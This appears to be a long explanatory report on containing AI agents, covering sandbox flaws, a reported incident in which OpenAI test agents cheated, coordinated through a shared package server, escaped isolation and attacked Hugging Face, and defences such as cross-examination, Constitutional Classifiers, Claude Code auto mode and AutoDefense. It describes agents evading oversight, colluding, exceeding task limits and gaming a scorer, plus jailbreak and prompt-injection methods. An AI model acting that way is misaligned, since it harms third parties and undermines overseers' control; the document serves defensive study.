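The filter in Cowork worked as designed, but the one in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, had a flaw. The security start-up AIR disclosed it on 12 October 2026, and Smalley (2026) reported it the next day in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. The flaw involves digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity to one another. An agent could exploit it to make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one.

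The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its records would show nothing unusual. To notice the leak, a defender would need to see which connections the approved server made afterwards, and that server may belong to another company. AIR knew of no case of anyone using the flaw, but could not rule it out. It said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Until such a filter is fixed, the safest course is to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

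Filters on commands can also fail. Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake, had a list of commands it could run without human approval. Willison describes how instructions hidden in a project's introductory text got the agent to run an attacker's program inside a command on that list. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison distrusts such lists in general because a command that looks harmless can contain another one. He would rather assume that an agent's command can do anything the computer lets it do.

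Anthropic reports that across its products, the standard isolation software held, and the parts that failed were ones it had written itself, including the network filter in Cowork. Attackers have had years to test the standard software but only months to test Anthropic's additions. This is a good reason to review custom filters first, though the standard software may still have faults.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared server

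The most serious failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called the flag. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, to measure what the models could do without them.

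The agents also needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to Artifactory, a server that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet. With this login, any agent could leave notes on the server for others to read without exploiting a security flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent used the server in May to ask whether anyone had a file it was missing, and others found the note and added their own. Agents later exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet through it.

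METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

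Most of the trouble started with tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas METR's investigation concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Most had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. The scorer did not check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

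No outsider jailbroke these agents, and no human told them to attack anyone, so the incident is evidence about isolation, not jailbreak rates. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

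OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
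| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had taken it over | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By the last of these dates, the attack on Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier and the company had already announced it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

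The repair in early July blocked the flaws that OpenAI knew about but kept the shared server. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board, written in folder names instead of files. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of the server. They used it to become administrators again. A defender who finds one compromised agent therefore has to search every shared store for anything it may have left for other agents.

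OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, so that a fault in one layer does not open a way out. Automated monitors also read the agents' reasoning when OpenAI tests its more capable models. Staff are supposed to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

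OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test favours the monitors because OpenAI had already improved them using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

### Bad engineering or a limit of sandboxing?

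Horatau (2026), a security engineer, regards the July incident as an ordinary security failure in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, and objects mainly to the design. OpenAI put agents in separate containers but gave them all access to one server that could also reach the internet. Many agents used the same login, so the server could not tell them apart. Security engineers have dealt with this problem for more than 30 years. Browser makers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that what OpenAI presents as evidence of the model's ability is also a product of the environment it ran in.

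The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further in a comment that Willison quotes. He thinks an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in the same way, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Ptacek wrote this a day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement and a month before the technical report, so he could not have known how many new flaws the agents had found. Nobody seems to have tested his guess about older models.

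Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation better. After the news from OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Claude got into real systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and treated these systems as part of the exercise. Trying to connect to any public website before the first run would have revealed the open connection.

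The blogger Martin Alderson adds that detecting an attack does not contain it. Alerts went off at OpenAI, but staff dismissed them. He also quotes Anthropic's admission that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. People get used to dismissing alarms when most are false, whereas a network rule that blocks the connection does not depend on anyone's attention.

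In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that better sandboxes will be enough. He agrees that OpenAI handled the incident badly, failing to act on what a team saw in May and leaving a known flaw in its Linux software unpatched for weeks. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face. Defenders cannot patch a flaw they don't know about, and an agent that can look for new ones all day will test every program it can reach.

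Green also notes that the escapes continued after the August reports. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, but not out of Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine built for security.

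His other reason is that the agents sat in separate sandboxes, yet the instructions they left for one another changed what the recipients did. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated because an attack on Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused and left. Green thinks that email, Slack or shared documents could serve as the package server did, letting instructions spread between independently deployed agents.

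Horatau explains the July events better. Separate logins and a package server that agents could not write to would have prevented the message board, or at least made it much harder to build. Responders also had enough information to stop the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The unknown flaws are harder for his side to explain, but OpenAI has now largely adopted the answer he would give, which is to add more independent layers. OpenAI's technical report concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

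Green's point about communication matters more for a multi-agent system. OpenAI could remove the channel between its test agents because they had no need to talk to each other, but the four agents in the purchasing system cannot work without one. Their sandboxes can limit the web reader to passing a table to the coder and prevent both from writing anywhere else. The coder still has to receive the table, including anything the supplier managed to put into it.

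### Permitted actions and harmful text

Even in a flawless sandbox, an agent could misuse the access it needs for its job. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking function it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. Such an agent could cancel a stranger's booking without breaking the sandbox's rules.

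CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition. An agent that delegates work to another should be able to pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones. The purchasing department could let the reporter send one email per request, to the person who asked, instead of giving it free use of the mailbox. That rule would stop the price list from going to the supplier, but the reporter could still send the right person a table in which the doctored page had changed the cheapest price.

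A sandbox also does not stop harmful text. If a user gets the coordinator to produce a convincing fake invoice, the invoice reaches the user as an ordinary reply, and no agent has to open a forbidden file, contact an unapproved address or use a stolen password.

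## Using one model to check another's output

To stop the fake invoice, a person or a model has to read it and decide whether it is acceptable. Agents produce far too much text for people to read, so developers usually give the job to a second language model. In cross-examination, the second model questions the first about its output and looks for contradictions. Researchers developed this method to catch wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

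### How cross-examination works

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) calls the model that makes a claim the examinee and the model that questions it the examiner. In the paper's example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. This time the examinee answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.

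The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds. In this example, it asks about Hymenaeus, and the reply again conflicts with the original claim, so the examiner concludes that the claim is incorrect. If an examiner gives no clear verdict, the method counts the claim as rejected.

Cross-examination assumes that a model that has made something up will probably contradict itself when asked about it in a different way. The examiner does not look anything up, so the same model can act as both examiner and examinee, with different instructions for each role.

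Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-3 examine their own answers, and had ChatGPT examine those of LLaMA-7B. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Precision here is the share of rejected claims that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. These are the results when ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times and two rejections were enough to reject it:

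| Benchmark | Claims that were correct | Precision | Recall | Correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 2.8% |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 4.4% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 14.3% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 15.0% |

The last column is the false-block rate, which can be calculated from the other three. ChatGPT made many more mistakes on PopQA than on LAMA, so the false-block rate is about five times as high on PopQA, even though precision is almost the same.

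Simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 18% to 36% of its wrong claims, so cross-examination improves detection. However, it requires many questions, with six or seven per examination and three examinations per claim.

The method fails when the examinee's mistakes are consistent with one another. The researchers read 96 examinations, and in about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions wrongly. One model gave the number of corners on an octahedron as eight and, when questioned, answered that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, but both answers are true of a cube, so they did not contradict each other.

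A harmful answer can be both true and consistent, so an examiner that looks for contradictions may miss it. Suppose a user has persuaded a coding agent to write a program that steals passwords. The examiner could ask which files the program reads and where it sends them, and the agent could answer every question truthfully. The examiner would be more likely to reject a broken password stealer than a working one.

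*LM vs LM* covers only factual errors, so its precision and recall don't measure how many jailbreaks the method would stop. Questioning may be more useful against prompt injection. If the reporter has emailed the price list to a stranger, it cannot cite any instruction in the user's request to do so. But the examiner would have to compare the action with the request, which is a different task from finding contradictions.

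### Asking whether an answer is harmful

A more direct check is to ask a model whether a text is harmful. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model, then had each model judge both sets:

| Checker | Answers came from | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
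| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

It made little difference whether a model checked its own answers or another's, as the results, 98% and 100%, differed by one answer. The choice of checker and the order of the prompt had a much larger effect on false blocks. When the question came before the text instead of after it, Llama 2 blocked 42% of its own harmless answers and 80% of GPT-3.5's, and one of the blocked answers explained how to open a spreadsheet.

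Phute and colleagues say their method reduced attack success to "virtually 0", but they did not test attacks on the checker. They selected explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 and could not get a well-known automated attack to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) added adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker optimises to mislead a model. General-purpose models still recognised harmful material better than specialised filters such as Llama Guard, though the paper acknowledges that attacks on this kind of check exist.

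Checking a finished answer delays it. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the delay by having a second model check the user's prompt while the first writes its answer. The second model looks for a harmful passage in the prompt or works out what the user intends. For an ordinary prompt, it only has to reply "No", usually before the first model starts answering.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, average attack success fell to 23.6%, an average relative reduction of about 66%. With GPT-4 in both roles, it fell to 5.0%, an average relative reduction of about 88%. The reductions for GPT-3.5 ranged from 9% for one attack to 97% for another. On 805 ordinary prompts, the check barely changed the number GPT-3.5 let through and lowered the number for GPT-4 by 2.77%. In three of the four set-ups, over 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay.

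Checking the prompt can block a request before it does any harm, but it cannot detect an answer that is more harmful than the request suggested. Checking the answer can detect this, but in the purchasing system the check has to happen before the reporter sends the email. Using both takes more computation, and a harmless request could be blocked at either check.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains special models for both jobs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, and train two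 classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody submitted a method that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

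But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, too much for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. These are good results, but it was the prototype, not this version, that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

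In a sample of the human attackers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The initial 14% rate was low because many attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model rarely gave a harmful answer.

Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, but the 2025 paper reports none. The paper attributes one apparent success to a fault in the software around the classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of words.

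### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces so that the prompt classifier missed it, or get the model to answer in coded language that the answer classifier could not interpret without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

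The new design reads each answer together with its prompt. To save money, it first uses a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the protected model's internal activity whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe costs almost nothing. Only exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

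*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Training the probe was awkward because each example had a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the places the probe scored as most harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

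They compared four versions. In the table, a serious attack is one that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| Version | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
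| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reductions are impressive. A 0.05% refusal rate means 50 refusals in 100,000 requests, compared with nearly 5,000 for the hypothetical filter with a 5% false-block rate. The improvement in security is less certain, because the newest version's attack success rate is based on one successful attack. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest version's rate of 0.019. The versions are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the programme.

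Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest version in about 1,700 hours. Nobody found one for the third version during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. It is therefore encouraging when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, but that does not rule one out.

These classifiers cover weapons that could kill large numbers of people, so they would not stop a fake invoice unless somebody wrote a constitution for fraud and trained new classifiers. If the purchasing department rents its models over the internet, it could not add the probe itself, because the probe needs access to a model's internal activity.

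Some of Anthropic's newer models have classifiers for other subjects. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, has a set designed to block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The equivalent counts were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The lower count looks like progress, but it could be due to better training as much as to the classifiers, and 0DIN lost access before it had finished testing.

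Anthropic disputed a publicised jailbreak of Fable 5. SecurityWeek journalist Eduard Kovacs reported the company's reply that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### Checking actions in Claude Code

A checker can also judge what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces many of the permission requests users had been approving almost automatically. Before the agent runs a command, a classifier decides whether the user has authorised it. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews what the first stage blocked.

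Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions. In these, an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user asked for, such as by deleting shared copies of a project after a vague request to tidy up. No attacker is involved, so the figure doesn't measure how well auto mode stops jailbreaks.

The classifier missed nine of 52 real cases (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier usually recognised that the missed actions were dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to them. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

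False blocks do less harm here than in a chat service, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can look for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

When a coordinator agent delegates a job, the worker treats the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything the worker does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the job before handing it over. When the result comes back, it checks the worker's actions in case the worker was misled by something it read, but this second check only adds a warning.

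Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. They also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early in the session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

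Anthropic also had an outside group, Apollo Research, test the system by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking data or committing fraud. Against three recent Claude models, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off and none succeeded with it on, so the checker could add little protection in this test.

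The results for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, are better evidence of what a checker can do. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Codex's automatic review mode, a reduction of about 13 percentage points, or 69%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

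BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much less favourable results. Across 128 scenarios, such as restarting services and deleting old files, auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Some actions never reached the classifier because auto mode allows certain kinds, such as edits within the project folder, without checking them. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the risky actions that did reach it.

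The scenarios deliberately varied how precise the user's request was, and the classifier is weakest on vague ones. A model also labelled which actions were risky, with some human verification. Even so, the difference between 17% and 81% is too large to dismiss, and it gives anyone relying on auto mode good reason to test it on requests like those their own users make.

### Debate and a watching agent

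In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This is meant to let the models correct one another's mistakes, but it can also spread a mistake, or an attacker's message, to models that were right at first.

In *GUARDIAN* (2025), Zhou, Wang and Yang tested debates among four agents, one of which an attacker had instructed to introduce errors. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, a GPT-4o debate was 70.2% accurate under this attack and 80.1% accurate in a test without the attacker. A GPT-3.5 debate was 42.2% accurate with the attacker and 54.5% without.

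Extra criticism did not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues also tried two earlier error-detection methods, Challenger and Inspector. With GPT-4o under the same attack, accuracy on MMLU was 45.2% with Challenger and 38.6% with Inspector, compared with 70.2% for plain debate. With GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems, both methods did better than plain debate. Each test used 100 questions and three runs, so small differences mean little, but a drop of 25 points or more is hard to attribute to chance.

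The attacker in these tests wanted wrong answers rather than harmful ones. One compromised participant could steer the debate, and an attacker seeking harmful output would try the same method, but the tests did not measure how often that would work. In the purchasing system, a debate between the web reader, the coder and the reporter would give the doctored page's text a chance to influence all three.

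Another option is to have a single agent watch the others. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (Barua, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) simulated several kinds of attack and reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro detected rogue agents with 94% accuracy, in a simulated network where the researchers had scripted the responses in advance. People sometimes cite the paper for this figure, but it does not measure the rate of jailbreaks stopped.

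The number itself is also doubtful. The same table gives error rates of 4% on harmless cases and 3% on harmful ones, so the accuracy should be between 96% and 97% whatever the mix of cases. Elsewhere, the paper describes the table as a test of how human the models' writing seems.

In the paper's jailbreak tests, attack success ranged from 68.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 80.1% for a small DeepSeek model, and rose with prompt length for all five models. This fits research on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. But long prompts can differ from short ones in other ways, so length may not be the whole cause. The simulation included a guard meant to block harmful replies, but the results do not compare attack success with and without it, so they cannot show how much it helped.

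### Why checkers fail

A checker has to read text that an attacker may have influenced. If the doctored page can mislead the web reader, it may also mislead a model that checks the web reader's summary.

In auto mode, Anthropic hides most of that text from the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier that a dangerous command was safe. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without it, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel.

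*Constitutional Classifiers++* seems to support the opposite conclusion, since its checker improved when it could read more. But the two systems defend against different threats. In a chat service the attacker is the user, and the checker needs the user's prompt to interpret a coded answer. Auto mode mainly guards against mistakes and planted instructions, so it treats the user's words as the best evidence of what is allowed. The purchasing department faces both dangers, and a checker that trusts the user will not stop an employee who asks for a password stealer.

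Checkers also tend to make the same mistakes as the models they check, or as each other, because models learn from similar text and developers often train one on another's output. For instance, the automated judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this overlap in their own classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The rankings produced by two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely than those produced by the probe and one of the classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needs far less compute than the smaller classifier. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, so the results slightly overstate how well all the combinations work.

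Anthropic's study of paid testers makes it possible to calculate how much a model's mistakes overlap with people's, though not with another model's. Auto mode's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too, so a human reviewer would have caught fewer of them than the testers' overall rate suggests.

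Repeating a check with the same model can still help when its mistakes are partly random. When GPT-3 examined its own claims in *LM vs LM*, a single examination found 65% to 70% of the wrong claims, depending on the benchmark, and a majority vote over three found 71% to 78%. On three of the benchmarks, the gain was about what three independent examinations would give, or more. On PopQA, the share found rose only from 69.1% to 71.4%, whereas independent examinations would have raised it to about 77%.

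The purchasing department's second check should therefore work differently from the first. It could combine a model that reads the reporter's emails with the fixed limit on who may receive them. A cleverly worded sentence on the supplier's page might mislead both the reporter and the model checking it, but it would not change the list of permitted recipients.

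## Using a team of guard agents to vet answers

A checking model has to work out what an answer is for, guess what the user wanted and reach a verdict. A small model given all three tasks in one prompt tends to skip steps, so *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several guard agents, each with one task. The system is a response filter that withholds the protected model's answer until the guards reach a verdict. It does not read the messages that agents send each other before that answer is produced.

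### How AutoDefense works

Suppose an employee has used a jailbreak to make the purchasing system write a fake invoice. AutoDefense puts the invoice into a template with OpenAI's content policy and passes it to a guard called the intention analyser, which describes what the text seems meant to do. The prompt analyser then infers what the user probably asked for, in plain words, without any jailbreak. Here, that might be a request to bill a company for goods that nobody delivered. The judge reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid.

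A coordinator passes the messages along in a fixed order and reminds each guard of its role. Each guard has its own instructions, with one worked example, and cannot read the others' instructions. The user receives the answer unchanged if the judge accepts it, and a standard refusal otherwise.

The guards never read the user's request, because the wording that misled the protected model could mislead them too. Instead, they use a request inferred from the model's answer. Zeng and colleagues expected a plainly worded harmful request to trigger the guards' safety training even when the answer alone did not.

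The drawback is that some harmful answers look the same as harmless ones. A fake invoice may match an honest supplier's word for word, and the prompt analyser could just as easily infer an honest request from it. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the prompt together with the answer for a similar reason, since attackers had persuaded models to answer in coded language.

### The headline result

Zeng and colleagues took 390 harmful questions on 13 forbidden subjects, such as illegal activity and hate speech, and put each into a jailbreak that combines two known techniques. GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, giving 1,950 answers. To measure false blocks, the researchers used 1,000 ordinary requests and answers from a public collection. A keyword search identified plain refusals, and GPT-4 decided which of the remaining answers were harmful. The researchers had developed the guards'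 instructions using a separate, smaller set of prompts.

With guards running on LLaMA-2-13b, a small open model, attack success fell from 55.74% to 7.95%:

| Defence for GPT-3.5 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 55.74% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53.79% |
| Self Defense (asking a model whether the answer is harmful) | 43.64% |
| Llama Guard, reading the answer only | 29.44% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 22.31% |
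| Llama Guard, reading request and answer | 21.28% |
| One AutoDefense guard | 9.44% |
| Three AutoDefense guards | 7.95% |

A single guard that went through the same three steps by itself cut attack success to 9.44%, which is 97% of the reduction achieved with three guards. The difference between one guard and three is 29 answers out of 1,950. Self Defense also uses a single check but has no such steps, and Zeng and colleagues attribute their single guard's large advantage over it to the steps.

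Self Defense did far worse here than in Phute and colleagues' tests, which used explicitly harmful answers. The 43.64% figure probably better reflects how well it works against a real jailbreak.

The comparison with other defences covers only attack success. Without false-block rates for Llama Guard and the safety reminder, it doesn't show which defence is best for a system with honest users. For AutoDefense, one guard blocked 9.24% of harmless answers and three blocked 6.76%, so with this model the team did better on false blocks as well as attack success.

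In a second test, which used a different jailbreak and Vicuna-13B as the protected model, the attack succeeded 5.38% of the time with three guards and 24.81% of the time with Llama Guard. This supports the idea that a filter on answers depends less on how the attacker worded the request. Neither jailbreak targeted the guards.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that judging a model by a single answer to each question understates its vulnerability. In the AutoDefense test, which gave the attacker five tries at each question, 155 harmful answers got past the three guards. These could have come from as few as 31 questions or as many as 155, so the attacker got a harmful answer to between 8% and 40% of the questions.

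### One guard or three?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine different models as guards. GPT-3.5 was always the protected model:

| Guard model | Attack success, one guard | Attack success, three guards | Harmless answers blocked, one guard | Harmless answers blocked, three guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
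| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| Mistral-7b | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-7b | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-13b | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna-33b | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Of the nine models, only LLaMA-2-13b, the model behind the headline figure, and Vicuna-33b stopped more attacks and blocked fewer harmless answers when working as a team. LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-70b also stopped more attacks but blocked many more harmless answers. The other five models blocked fewer harmless answers but let more attacks through.

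With GPT-3.5 as the guard, attack success nearly doubled, from 7.44% to 13.95%, while false blocks fell from 4.44% to 0.96%. Even so, the accuracy Zeng and colleagues report rose from 94.72% to 95.40%. Accuracy weights every judgement equally, and the published figures fit a mix in which about 72% of judgements concerned harmless answers, as if the guards had judged each of the 1,000 pairs five times. A filter can easily score higher on such a mix by becoming more lenient.

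A team of LLaMA-2-7b guards achieved the lowest attack success rate in the table, 3.13%, but wrongly blocked 37.32% of harmless answers. To reduce these false blocks, Zeng and colleagues added a fourth guard, Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe requests and answers. Llama Guard works better when it can read the request, so they gave it the requests that the prompt analyser had inferred.

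False blocks fell to 6.80%, but attack success rose to 11.08%. A single LLaMA-2-7b guard had a false-block rate of 17.16% and an attack success rate of 10.87%, so the team of four wrongly blocked far fewer requests but was no better at stopping attacks. Because the team combined Llama Guard, a trained classifier, with general-purpose models, the drop in false blocks may be due more to Llama Guard than to the size of the team.

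Zeng and colleagues think that dividing the task helps models that struggle to follow long instructions, and that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b can manage with one guard. If so, dividing it should help less today, because current models follow much longer instructions than any model in the table could. But the explanation does not fully fit the results, because three guards also let more attacks through with the small models Mistral-7b and Vicuna-7b.

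More guards also take longer. On an Nvidia H100, a processor for running AI models, LLaMA-2-13b took an average of 2.81 seconds to vet an answer with one guard, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. The single guard was faster partly because it sometimes skipped reasoning steps, which the team design is meant to prevent. The user has to wait for the verdict even when the answer is harmless.

### A reproduction with three jailbreaks

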